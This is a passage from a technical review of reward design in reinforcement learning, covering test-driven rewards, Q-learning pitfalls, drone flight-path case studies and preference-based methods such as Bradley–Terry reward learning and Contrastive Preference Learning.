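A designer who can list the requirements but does not know how to weight them may not need human comparisons. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025) replaces the reward with tests on whole trajectories. Pass-fail tests define success, and indicative tests measure progress. For a delivery drone, pass-fail tests might require it to arrive, stay out of forbidden cells and land with 20% of its battery left, while indicative tests would record the remaining distance and charge. A drone that kept circling a checkpoint would fail the arrival test.

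A fixed rule compares pairs of trajectories. Two that pass every test are tied, and otherwise the one that passes more tests ranks higher. If both pass the same number, the rule compares them first on the hardest tests, which are those that past trajectories passed least often, and then on the indicative tests. The program learns a score for whole trajectories from these comparisons and divides it into rewards for individual steps, which an ordinary algorithm can maximise.

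Yu and colleagues tested this with SAC on simulated robots. In one task, a two-legged robot had to run fast, keep its torso upright and hold it above a certain height. The standard reward weighted height three times as heavily as uprightness, yet the policy trained on it stayed upright but ran with its torso too low. The test-driven policy met all three requirements more fully at a similar speed, although its posture and speed were less steady.

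Over ten runs per task, test-driven training matched or beat training on the hand-written rewards, but it was slower at first. With PPO instead of SAC, it did much worse on some tasks. Yu and colleagues proved that training brings the policy closer to passing every test if the learned score never ranks a trajectory above one that is closer to passing them all. Their comparison rule only estimates that closeness, so the proof does not guarantee success in practice.

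The tests used the same measurements as the hand-written rewards, so the experiments show that a designer can avoid choosing weights, but they don't show that tests reveal forgotten requirements. For example, the drone can still fly through forbidden cells if nobody writes a test for them.

### What is different about Q-learning

A badly specified reward harms every method that maximises it. Pan and colleagues found this harm with PPO and SAC, and a classical planner with the same rewards and horizon would also circle the checkpoint. But a few features of Q-learning affect how a bad reward or a hint works.

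Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding the potential Φ(s) to the initial Q-value of every action in state s has the same effect on a Q-learner's choices as adding the potential-based shaping reward to every move. This is an advantage because a designer can give the vehicle a hint without changing its reward. The equivalence holds when Q-values are stored in a table and the exploration rule depends only on differences between them, as epsilon-greedy does. It does not carry over exactly to neural networks.

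The original DQN clips every positive reward to 1, which can create a fault that was not in the designer's reward. If the designer raises the goal reward from 10 to 20 to stop the vehicle from circling, arriving scores 12.2 and circling scores 9.55. Clipping then cuts the goal reward to 1 and the score for arriving to 0.61, so the vehicle circles again.

Q-learning can also find loopholes that nobody has demonstrated. Because it learns off-policy, it can join the outward half of one recorded flight to the return half of another, producing a high-reward lap that no single flight contains. A program that only imitated the flights would be less likely to do so.

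A reward that works with one version of Q-learning may not work with another. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards in their food-and-water task and ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger during training. The ranking at a discount factor of γ = 0.99 had a correlation of only 0.07 with the ranking at γ = 0.8. With one reward, agents avoided hunger for a total of about 5,000 to 20,000 steps over 2,000 attempts at γ = 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 steps at γ = 0.8. In a smaller test with 107 rewards, the ranking for tabular Q-learning had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the ranking for Double DQN, a deep version of Q-learning. Random variation between runs may have lowered these correlations, but a designer who changes the algorithm or the discount factor should check the reward again.

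Slow credit assignment can also be mistaken for a bad reward. With an unclipped goal reward of 20, flying to the goal is the best behaviour. But with one-step updates, the reward for a lap reaches the first move after 10 laps, while the reward for the goal takes 50 successful trips to get there. Until then, the vehicle may circle even though the reward is right. To tell the two cases apart, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the total reward for the unwanted trajectory with the total for a version without the unwanted behaviour. If the unwanted trajectory scores higher, the designer needs to change the reward. If it scores lower, the fault is probably in exploration or credit assignment.

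## Case reports: Q-learning for drone flight paths

Many published uses of Q-learning for flight paths come from wireless communications, where a drone collects data from sensors or serves as a flying base station. In one example from the survey *The Emergence of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning* (2025), a drone earns a reward for the data it collects. It receives penalties for having to avoid a building or no-fly zone, for each movement before the task is complete, and for failing to land in time. *E2E-Fly* (2026), which describes a training system for four-rotor drones, notes that no systematic guideline exists for designing such rewards.

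### Graded and binary rewards

In *3D UAV Trajectory and Data Collection Optimisation via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Duong and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated drone (uncrewed aerial vehicle, or UAV) to collect data from groups of moving users and then land at a dock. Later work uses stronger versions of Q-learning, so the study is now a historical example, but it compared reward functions directly.

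The state is the drone's position on a three-dimensional grid, and the drone can move in six directions or hover. The reward is

β × (average data rate of the users served) + ζ × (arrival reward)

where β and ζ are weights. The binary arrival reward is 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere. The exponential version is also 1 at the dock, but elsewhere it is e^(−d), where d is the horizontal distance to the dock. If d is in grid cells, this comes to 0.37 one cell away and only about 0.00005 ten cells away.

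Nguyen and colleagues trained DQN and a *dueling* version, which estimates the value of a state and the advantage of each action separately and then combines them. They averaged five runs, each in a different setting. With three groups of users, the exponential reward sped up learning and raised scores. With five groups, it did better when β was no larger than ζ, but became less effective at higher ratios of β to ζ.

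The faster learning supports using graded rewards, which guide the drone before it has found the dock. The higher scores are weaker evidence, because the exponential reward gives some reward at every step, so the same flight scores higher with it than with the binary reward. Data throughput is a fairer measure, and its results were mixed. The binary reward produced the highest throughput with three groups, and the exponential reward did better with five. Nguyen and colleagues note that the exponential reward can make the drone fly straight ahead and miss data on the way. Throughput also fell as β rose, although β is the weight on throughput.

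A second comparison was between the "immediate" reward, which is the change in the reward from one step to the next, and the "episode" reward, which is the sum of these changes so far. The episode reward led to higher scores and throughput, even though the immediate reward indicates most directly whether the last move helped.

The reward formulas may explain this result. As with potential-based hints, the intermediate values cancel, so the episode reward equals the original reward at the current step, apart from a constant. Both versions therefore give feedback at every step, but they set different goals. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, rewarding changes keeps the final step's original reward at full weight but cuts the weight of every earlier one to a tenth, so the drone gains much less from collecting data on the way. The result does not show that delayed feedback is better, because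 the two versions differ in more than timing.

When combined with the exponential formula, the better-performing episode reward can also reward hovering more than landing. Counting only the arrival reward, the drone earns 1.27 for hovering one cell from the dock for four steps, but 1 for landing at once. The state omits which users the drone has already served.

### Reusing earlier training

A drone that has to learn each new city from scratch needs thousands of attempts. Sun, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Consumption Reduction for UAV Trajectory Training*, tried to reduce this by starting from a network trained elsewhere. Their drone carries a radio unit to a position from which it can serve 40 users, and should avoid areas with poor signal on the way. The state is its position, and it can move forward, backward, left or right. At each step the reward is

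−(penalty for leaving the area or wasting steps) − w₁ × (distance to target) − w₂ × (poor-signal penalty) + (arrival bonus)

The distance term helps guide the drone to the target, but it is not potential-based, so it can change which route is best. An extra step incurs a larger penalty far from the target than near it, so the drone has less reason to fly around an area of poor signal early in the trip than late in it.

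Sun and colleagues used a dueling Double DQN with multi-step targets, and compared the transferred network with the same kind of network trained from scratch. They tested both in two artificial cities and on real maps of Ottawa and Rosslyn, Virginia, where a ray-tracing program calculated the signal:

| Environment | Attempts to converge, from scratch | Attempts to converge, transferred | Training energy saved |
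|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial city 1 | 1,950 | 1,050 | 31% |
| Artificial city 2 | 2,430 | 1,350 | 59% |
| Ottawa | about 1,750 | about 1,000 | 45% or 47% (the paper gives both) |
| Rosslyn | 1,648 | 1,106 | 37% |

Transferred weights help in the same way as good initial Q-values. Both networks used multi-step targets, so the comparison does not show whether those targets helped. The energy figures cover only training in the new environment. In the artificial cities, transfer saved 0.7 and 1.3 watt-hours, so using it for a single new city might save less energy than it took to train the original network.

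Eldeeb and Alves (2025), in *Resilient UAV Trajectory Planning via Few-Shot Meta-Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone entirely from recorded data. It flies over a field of ten by ten cells with ten battery-powered sensors. At each step it moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and chooses one sensor to transmit, which makes 50 possible actions. The state contains the drone's position and the age of the latest data from each sensor. The reward is meant to be

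−(weighted sum of the data ages) − λ × (average transmission power)

The printed formula adds the power term, which would reward using more power. Eldeeb and Alves say the aim is to reduce both quantities, so the sign is probably a misprint.

The method combined conservative Q-learning (CQL) with *meta-learning*, training on several related tasks to find initial weights that adapt quickly to a new one. The eight training tasks differed in λ, so the method could also help a designer who wants to try different values of λ. For the new task, the program had 500 recorded moves from a DQN agent that had learned by flying in the simulator.

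Ordinary DQN failed to learn from these recordings, with or without meta-learning, which fits the earlier account of offline overestimation. CQL needed more than 100 rounds of training to converge, and CQL with meta-learning needed fewer than 40. After 50 rounds, the results were:

| Method | Data age (time steps) | Transmission power |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 28 | 6 mW |
| CQL with meta-learning | 6 | 1.6 mW |
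| DQN, trained by flying | 7 | 2.2 mW |

This comparison stopped before ordinary CQL had converged. With more training, CQL also found a better policy than the DQN agent. Meta-learning therefore mainly made learning faster, using data from eight other tasks. The recordings came from an agent that had practised in the simulator, so the method avoids new trial flights only if suitable recordings already exist.

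### Two small maps

Deep Q-learning can fail even on a small map with a reward at every step. *UAV Trajectory Optimization via Improved Noisy Deep Q-Network* (Zhang, Cheraghy and colleagues, 2026) uses a 15-by-15 grid with obstacles. The drone has 40 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one, and needs at least 28. At each step it can move in one of four directions or hover. The state contains the drone's position, the obstacles' positions and the signal strength.

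The reward has seven weighted terms:

- minus the squared distance to the goal
- plus the squared length of the last move
- plus the step limit minus that squared length
- plus the drone's coordinates
- plus the goal's coordinates minus the drone's
- plus the squared distances to the obstacles, each less a required minimum
- plus the signal strength, less a required minimum

If the drone hits an obstacle, the reward becomes minus the absolute value of this sum. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by experiment.

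Several terms partly cancel, because the formula adds the length of the move in one term and subtracts it in the next, and does the same with the drone's coordinates. The signal term barely distinguishes one route across the map from another, because the printed formula makes the signal fall to 0.08 one cell from the base station and 0.00005 two cells away.

Zhang and colleagues replaced epsilon-greedy exploration with a *noisy network*, which adds random noise of a learned size to its weights. Their program increases the noise when the drone succeeds on fewer than 30% of recent attempts and reduces it above 80%. They also used Double DQN and updated the target network gradually. Over 5,000 attempts, the improved network reached a reward of nearly 100 and settled at 28 steps. A standard noisy network reached a similar reward but learned more slowly, and its flights varied between 28 and 30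 steps. Standard DQN ended at a reward of about 60. Both it and Double DQN usually took around 40 steps, which suggests that their flights ran out of time.

The step counts are more informative than the 40-point difference in reward, because the size of that difference depends on the chosen weights. A total reward of 100 over 28 steps averages 3.6 per step, and the printed formula has no bonus for arrival, so a drone would probably score more by hovering beside the goal until the time limit than by reaching it. The trained drone did reach the goal, so the program may have used a different reward formula from the printed one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still learns from single-step targets and has difficulty capturing long-term rewards.

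In *Quantum-Driven State-Reduction for Reliable UAV Trajectory Optimization in Low-Altitude Networks*, Kaleem, Afaq and colleagues (2025) simplify the map rather than the exploration. Three drones serve 100 ground users, 20 of whom have priority, in an area of one square kilometre. An annealing algorithm, run on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one, reduces a dense set of possible positions to 33 waypoints. Each drone then learns its own Q-table using the basic one-step rule and epsilon-greedy exploration. A drone's state is its current waypoint, and its actions are moves to neighbouring waypoints.

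The reward consists only of penalties for users in *outage*, meaning that their signal is below a threshold. The penalty for priority users is 40 for each one in outage, plus 40 times the fraction of the drone's priority users in outage. For example, if one of five priority users is in outage, the penalty is 40 + 8 = 48. The penalty for other users is similar but has a lower weight.

Kaleem and colleagues describe Q-learning on this small graph as lightweight, stable and sample-efficient, and saw no clear benefit in PPO or DDPG unless the drones' movements became continuous. This is plausible because each table would have only 1,056 entries even if every waypoint connected to every other, and each drone makes 40,000 moves in training. Each drone also receives a reward at every step, so it does not have to search for one, and value estimates have to propagate across only a few waypoints. Q-learning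 is adequate when a designer can reduce a problem to this size without removing the good routes. However, the convergence theorem does not strictly apply, because the interference each drone faces changes as the other drones change their behaviour.

All three methods used the same Q-learner, so the experiment compared ways of choosing waypoints rather than learning algorithms. Mean outage was 15% with the new waypoints, 35% with waypoints chosen by signal strength, and 49% with waypoints chosen by *k*-means, a standard clustering method. The 15% figure is doubtful because the reported rates are 10% for priority users and 14% for other users, and an average of the two cannot exceed 14%.

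The printed reward also has a loophole. It penalises a drone only for the users it serves, so the drone could avoid all penalties by flying where no user connects to it. The reported rewards settle at 200–250, although a sum of penalties cannot be positive. Kaleem and colleagues describe the plotted reward as rising with the number of priority users who have a good signal, and adding a bonus for those users to the printed reward would reduce the incentive to fly away.

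### What the scores measure

Like the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, these drone studies often leave the exact reward unclear. Steps, outages, data age and power are better measures than total reward because they mean something outside the study. But the designers also built their rewards from these quantities, so, as with hand-written tests, a drone can score well on them and still fail a requirement the designers forgot.

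Only Nguyen and colleagues report averaging over several training runs, but their five runs took place in five different settings, so the effects of chance can't be separated from those of the environment. All five studies tested their drones in simulation. The simulations using ray-traced maps of Ottawa and Rosslyn are the most realistic, but they omit wind and errors in the drone's position.

The comparisons also include only Q-learning methods. A fair test would add a conventional planner. For example, breadth-first search would find a shortest route on the 15-by-15 grid with known obstacles after examining at most 225 cells.

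### Learning from corrected crashes

Some recent navigation studies no longer specify a reward for each step. *AeroDPO* (Xu, Wang and Wan, August 2026) describes a drone that follows written instructions using camera images. A two-billion-parameter model chooses how far to move forward, up or down, and how far to turn. The model first learned by imitating expert flights, but it collided on 34% of test routes in familiar environments and 47% in new ones.

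Xu and colleagues argue that penalising the step on which a crash occurs does not work, because inertia may already have made the crash unavoidable, in which case the mistake was an earlier move. This is the credit assignment problem, and they avoid it by rewinding the simulator one or two steps and correcting the move made there.

In AeroDPO, the recorded move becomes the rejected action. The preferred action comes from an artificial potential field, a hand-written rule that draws the drone towards the target and pushes it away from obstacles. The program changes only the parts of the move that need correction, such as height or heading. A larger vision-language model then removes ambiguous examples, leaving 2,005 of 3,855 pairs. Direct preference optimisation uses these pairs to train the drone's model to favour the preferred actions. No person compares flights in AeroDPO, whereas Merk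 and colleagues used a person's choices between clips of drone acrobatics.

The table gives success rates, with collision rates in brackets. In the last column, the potential field corrects the original model during flight:

| Test routes | Imitation | AeroDPO | Imitation with live corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar environments | 49% (34%) | 61% (27%) | 60% (20%) |
| New objects | 60% (26%) | 67% (17%) | 71% (12%) |
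| New environments | 41% (47%) | 49% (36%) | 43% (37%) |

AeroDPO clearly improved on imitation. Live corrections did about as well as AeroDPO or better, except in new environments, but unlike AeroDPO they need depth cameras and extra computation during flight. In another test, Xu and colleagues let the preferred action change every part of the move. Collisions in new environments fell further, to 29%, but failures without a collision rose from 10% to 23%, partly because the drone hovered too much.

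The study compares AeroDPO with imitation and other navigation models, but not with Q-learning or a version trained on a hand-written stepwise reward. It therefore does not show that preference pairs work better than Q-learning. The method still depends on its designers' judgement, since they designed the potential field and chose to rewind one or two steps.

*AeroRSI* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) started from the same imitation model but tested each proposed correction by letting the drone fly on from it. Each continuation receives a score for progress, with a penalty for failure and a bonus for success. This score estimates the action's Q-value under the current policy, without bootstrapping from other estimates. After three rounds, the success rate rose from 46.4% to 67.5%, 10.6 percentage points above AeroDPO. Rule-based corrections harmed the model when it imitated them directly, but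 became useful once a continued flight had confirmed them.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much chance affects the results. Testing the same model twice changed the outcome on about a quarter of the routes and the overall success rate by up to two points. AeroDPO's improvements over imitation are much larger than two points, but its 3-point deficit against live corrections on new objects could be noise, because that test contains only 629 of the 3,005 routes.

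Preferences can also contain a hand-weighted reward. In *Speaking the Navigator's Language*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite short instructions for a drone whose policy stays fixed. They ranked the resulting flights by a score weighted 50% on success, 30% on path efficiency and 20% on final distance. The model receives only comparisons between flights, but many of those comparisons depend on the weights the designers chose.

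### Scoring whole flights

Some instructions describe the path as well as the destination. For example, a drone may have to pass to the left of one object and to the right of the next. In *Towards Precise Intent-Aligned VLA Aerial Navigation via Expert-Guided GRPO* (June 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues argue that a reward for the final outcome doesn't account for safety, smoothness or the intended manner of flight. The tasks were also too varied for one simple reward formula, so they used a large language model to score each whole flight against its instruction.

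Chen and colleagues build on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several flights for the same instruction. Each flight's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all flights score the same, every advantage is zero and the drone learns nothing, much like a Q-table before the first reward. To avoid this, they add one expert flight, produced by a rule-based program, to each group. In a group of eight where the drone's seven flights score 0 and the expert's scores 10, the expert flight has an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38. The drone then learns to act more like the expert, but its own failures all count as equally bad.

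Overall success rose from 26.1% with imitation to 55.6%. On the difficult tasks, the parts of the method contributed as follows:

| Training | Success rate | Intent score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 18.7% | 3.81 |
| With GRPO | 26.4% | 4.66 |
| With GRPO and expert flights | 43.1% | 6.20 |

The same language model supplied both the training reward and the intent score, so some of the rise in the score may come from flights that fit the model's scoring without matching the intent any better. Chen and colleagues compared the model's scores with the judgements of certified drone pilots on 10,000 flights and report high agreement, but give no figure. The success rate is a better guide because it is measured separately.

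The comparison included neither Q-learning nor a hand-written stepwise reward. On the difficult tasks, scoring whole flights added 7.7 percentage points to the success rate, and the expert flights added another 16.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the drone how to do things it rarely discovered by itself. The imitation model had not trained on those expert flights, so it is unclear how much of the improvement could have come from imitating them alone.

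## How preference-based methods replace the reward

To learn from comparisons, a program needs an assumption about how a judge's choice relates to the quality of the flights. Most methods use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. The model gives each *segment* (a short clip or a whole trajectory) a score S. The probability that the judge prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

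P = exp(S₁) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂))]

Two segments with equal scores each win half the time. A segment that leads by 1 wins with probability 0.73, and one that leads by 3 wins with probability 0.95. To fit the scores, the program minimises −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. Some inconsistency in the judge's answers is useful, because perfectly consistent answers reveal only the order of the segments. When the answers vary, a segment that wins 73 times out of 100 must have a smaller lead than one that wins 95 times.

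Some methods learn a reward from the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to train a policy on it. Others train the policy directly on the comparisons.

### Learning a reward first

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), made reward learning practical for deep neural networks. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

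1. The policy produces trajectories, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to maximise the rewards that a neural network predicts.
2. The program selects pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls it a tie or declines to compare them.
3. The program trains the network so that the summed predicted rewards of the clips, used as Bradley–Terry scores, explain the person's choices.

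The program averages the outputs of several such networks and prioritises questions about pairs on which they disagree. It also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

With 700 human answers per task, the system nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 answers. People also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward, by giving 900 answers in less than an hour. The results with human answers on the robot tasks and Atari games come from single runs.

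Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy's action probabilities directly, because they wanted a method that could handle a reward that changes as new answers arrive. A designer could use Q-learning instead, but the predicted reward would replace only the reward r in the update rule. The target would still include the highest estimated value at the next state, so bootstrapping errors could build up along the trip and the "max" would still favour overrated actions. The predicted rewards would add more errors. Moves in the replay memory would also have outdated rewards unless the program recalculated them.

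A reward learned from perfectly accurate comparisons can still be misspecified, because comparisons also leave its zero point undetermined. If both clips have 20 moves, adding 2 to every reward raises both scores by 40 and leaves the probability unchanged. But on the ten-by-ten grid, that addition would turn a reward of −1 per move into +1, and the vehicle would score more by never arriving. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that this problem ruined learning in grid worlds where attempts can end at different times, unless they added a correction.

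### Training the policy directly

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023) avoids both the reward model and the Q-function. CPL assumes that a judge's choice reflects how good the decisions in a segment were, so it scores a segment by the sum of its optimal advantages, A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), where V*(s) is the value of acting as well as possible from state s.

The derivation uses *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for varied behaviour. The quantity to maximise at each step is the reward minus α log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and α sets the size of the bonus. For a finite set of actions, the best policy is

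π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q*(s,b)/α)

where the sum covers all actions b. In this setting the value of a state is V*(s) = α log Σ exp(Q*(s,b)/α), so the denominator equals exp(V*(s)/α). Substituting this gives

π*(a|s) = exp([Q*(s,a) − V*(s)]/α) = exp(A*(s,a)/α)

and taking logarithms gives

A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

The program can therefore replace the unknown advantages in the Bradley–Terry model with the log-probabilities of the policy it is training. A segment's score becomes α times the sum of γᵗ log π(a|s) over its moves, where t is the move's position in the segment. Training is then a classification problem in which the policy is trained to give the preferred segment the higher score.

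Take α = 1 and no discounting, and suppose the policy gives the moves of the preferred segment a summed log-probability of −1.2 and those of the rejected segment −2.1. The difference is 0.9, so

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9)) ≈ 0.71

and the loss is −log 0.71 ≈ 0.34. If each segment has three moves, these sums correspond to probabilities of about 0.67 per move in the preferred segment and 0.50 per move in the rejected one. The update raises the log-probabilities of the preferred moves and lowers those of the rejected ones. No target contains an estimate of a later value, so the method has no bootstrapping errors to accumulate and no "max" to cause overestimation.

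Hejna and colleagues proved that CPL finds the best policy, but the proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a sufficiently flexible policy and a judge whose choices follow the advantage model. With limited data, many policies can fit equally well. Suppose a state has three actions and only the first two have been compared, with each preferred half the time. Action probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 produce the same loss as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although the second policy usually takes the action that nobody has judged. CPL can favour unrecorded actions in this way because the comparisons do not constrain them, whereas offline Q-learning can favour them because it overrates them. To discourage such policies, CPL gives the rejected segment's score less weight, an idea adapted from an earlier method called DPPO. The loss then falls when the policy gives higher probability to recorded actions in general.

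### The comparison with implicit Q-learning

Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with P-IQL, which learns a reward from preferences and then runs implicit Q-learning on it. They tested both on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using 64-step segments from recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. The table gives average success rates over the tasks. The imitation method first copies all segments, then only the preferred ones.

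| Segments and comparisons | Input | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 segments, every pair | Exact state | 51.3% | 56.2% | 66.6% |
| 20,000 segments, 10,000 pairs | Exact state | 51.4% | 63.1% | 67.9% |
| 2,500 segments, every pair | Images | 53.3% | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| 20,000 segments, 10,000 pairs | Images | 53.9% | 64.9% | 65.4% |

CPL outperformed P-IQL most clearly when trained on exact states and every possible comparison. With images and fewer comparisons, the two methods performed about equally. CPL was simpler because it trains one network, while P-IQL trains a reward function, two value functions and a policy. On images, CPL took 10.2 hours to train and P-IQL took 16.5.

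Labelling every pair of 2,500 segments takes about 3.1 million comparisons, which a person could provide only by ranking all the segments. The labels came from a program that used the Q-function of a soft actor-critic agent trained to 100% success. That agent had already found the goal and learned which moves led to it, so the experiment did not test whether CPL can solve those problems without help. The labels also matched CPL's assumption. In principle, this should not have disadvantaged P-IQL, because fitting a reward to such labels recovers the advantages, which are an unusually informative reward.

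A smaller test used 100 or 500 human comparisons per dataset for two simulated walking and hopping robots. Hejna and colleagues first trained a network to predict the human choices, then used it to label many more pairs. CPL scored higher than P-IQL on three of four datasets, with its largest lead on one of the hopping datasets (109 to 89). On the fourth, a walking dataset, CPL scored 48 to P-IQL's 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the single person who labelled that dataset followed fixed rules that did not match the advantage model.

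The 2023 comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates the repaired training targets for long tasks described earlier.

### Summed reward versus regret

Whether a method learns the intended goal depends partly on what people judge when they compare clips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge the total reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret*, which is how far the clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Regret is the sum of the optimal advantages with its sign reversed. When every action has a fixed outcome and there is no discounting, it equals

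regret = V*(start) − [reward in the clip + V*(end)]

Suppose the vehicle on the grid receives −1 per move and is 10 moves from the goal, so V*(start) = −10. One clip shows two moves towards the goal and another shows two moves away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split between them. The first clip ends at a value of −8 and has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. The second ends at −12 and has a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that the judge prefers the first clip 98% of the time, which is closer to what most people would choose.

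To test this on people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. After excluding participants who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the summed-reward model and led to better policies. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model, which otherwise produced policies worse than random movement.

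The study covers one simple game whose rewards the participants had learned in advance. To assess regret, a judge must recognise good decisions, which is harder when judging a drone in gusty wind than a van on a grid. *SP3O* (2026) argues that the regret model assumes too much knowledge of how the world responds to actions, and proposes a model between the two. Instructions can also change what people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training procedures and interfaces that lead people to follow a chosen preference model.

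When outcomes depend partly on luck, a bad decision can turn out well. If a drone takes a reckless shortcut and a gust carries it through safely, someone judging the outcome would prefer that flight to a careful detour, but someone judging the decision would not. Preferences between outcomes may be insufficient to identify the better action, even if the judge never makes a mistake. In an example adapted from Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives either a win or a loss of 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if a win gives 11 and worse if it gives 9. In both cases, a consistent judge of outcomes ranks a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss, so these rankings cannot be used to determine which action is better.

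If people do judge regret, the usual method of learning a reward instead learns an approximation of the optimal advantage and uses it as the reward, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. If the approximation were exact, this would do no harm, because the optimal advantage equals the true reward after potential-based shaping with each state's optimal value as its potential. This may explain why reward learning often works well despite a doubtful model of human judgement. It also means that Q-learning on such a reward could avoid the long chain of targets described earlier.

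The approximation is never exact in practice, and small errors can create loops with positive total reward. If the network assigns +0.05 instead of zero or less to each of four moves around a small square, the vehicle may circle forever, as it did with the checkpoint reward. Knox and colleagues recommend skipping the reinforcement-learning step and taking the action with the highest learned advantage in each state.

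The two models agree on complete trajectories that start in the same state, as long as each action has a fixed outcome. These trajectories have the same starting value and no reward is left to earn at the end, so only their total rewards differ. A designer could therefore avoid much of the dispute by showing judges whole flights. But *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this can make credit assignment harder, which is one reason to use short clips.

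### Exploration still needs a route to the goal

If a flight earns a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, all failed flights score the same. A person can still prefer the flight that came closer, so comparisons can guide learning before the first success. In the Atari racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely passes other cars. Christiano and colleagues found that people tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting policy beat one trained with the same type of algorithm on the game's own score.

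The judge still has to see a difference between the clips. When Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that compared true game scores, the program counted two clips without any points as a tie. People can also miss differences that matter. In the game Qbert, training on human answers failed to produce a policy that could finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

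Ranking failed trajectories, even accurately, does not produce a successful one. If every recorded flight stays in the first room of a building, comparisons can identify the best of those flights but provide no example of flight beyond that room. A policy trained only on those flights has to reach new places through its own exploration before anyone can judge what it does there.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, designed a method called LOPE for this problem. LOPE keeps the eight best trajectories so far and compares each new one with them. It then updates the policy twice, first to increase the environment reward and then to make it visit states similar to those in the preferred trajectories. As the policy improves, new trajectories replace the old ones and move the examples closer to the goal.

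In one test, an agent in a 26-by-36 grid had to collect a key, open a door and reach a treasure, which gave the only reward. LOPE learned the task faster and reached a higher success rate than the other methods. For a long time, PPO did not even learn to collect the key and open the door. LOPE never found the treasure without its preference step. It did find the treasure without the reward step, but was slow to learn the best policy.

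In a harder test, a four-legged robot had to learn to walk and then find its way through a maze. PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns a reward from preferences and trains an actor-critic agent on it, never reached the goal. LOPE learned to reach it and had the highest success rate. Both methods used preferences, so LOPE's success depended partly on how it used them.

Wang and colleagues used a program, not a person, to judge these trajectories. They placed waypoints along the route, and the program ranked trajectories higher if they passed waypoints farther along it. The waypoints were the key, the door and the entrance to the treasure room in the grid, and two corners and the goal in the maze. The comparisons therefore contained much of the route, which ordinary PPO was not given. The experiment shows that ranked waypoints can guide exploration. It doesn't show that they work better than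 rewarding the same waypoints, because Wang and colleagues did not test PPO with a bonus at each one.

LOPE also needs many judgements, because comparing 20 new trajectories with eight stored ones takes 160 comparisons. It did worse in the grid task when Wang and colleagues mislabelled 10%, 20% or 30% of the preferred trajectories.

### Credit assignment with one judgement per trajectory

Without discounting, CPL's loss depends only on the sum of each segment's log-probabilities, so it pushes up the log-probability of every move in the preferred segment equally, including any bad moves. The program can separate good moves from bad only by comparing many segments that combine them differently.

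Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many trajectories this takes when the agent can explore. In their main setting, the agent receives one number at the end of each trajectory, whose average is the total reward. They proved that a suitable algorithm comes within ε of the best policy after a number of trajectories of the order of

C × d × H³ / ε²

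apart from logarithmic factors, when the total reward lies between 0 and 1. H is the number of steps and d measures the complexity of the reward and value functions. The *coverability* C measures how widely different policies can spread out over the world. For a table, it is never larger than the number of state-action pairs.

The same bound holds for comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, apart from a constant that depends on how consistently the judge chooses. Learning from a judgement of the whole trajectory can therefore be feasible, and the bound is only about H times that of a similar algorithm with a reward at every step. The bound assumes that the program can represent the true rewards and values and every training target that arises. The algorithm also relies on optimistic exploration and must solve an optimisation problem that is impractical for large networks.

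Chen and colleagues' algorithm fits the rewards and Q-values together. They show that first fitting the reward to past trajectories, and then choosing optimistic Q-values for that fixed reward, can in the worst case fail no matter how many trajectories the agent collects. This is because a mistaken reward can keep the agent in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

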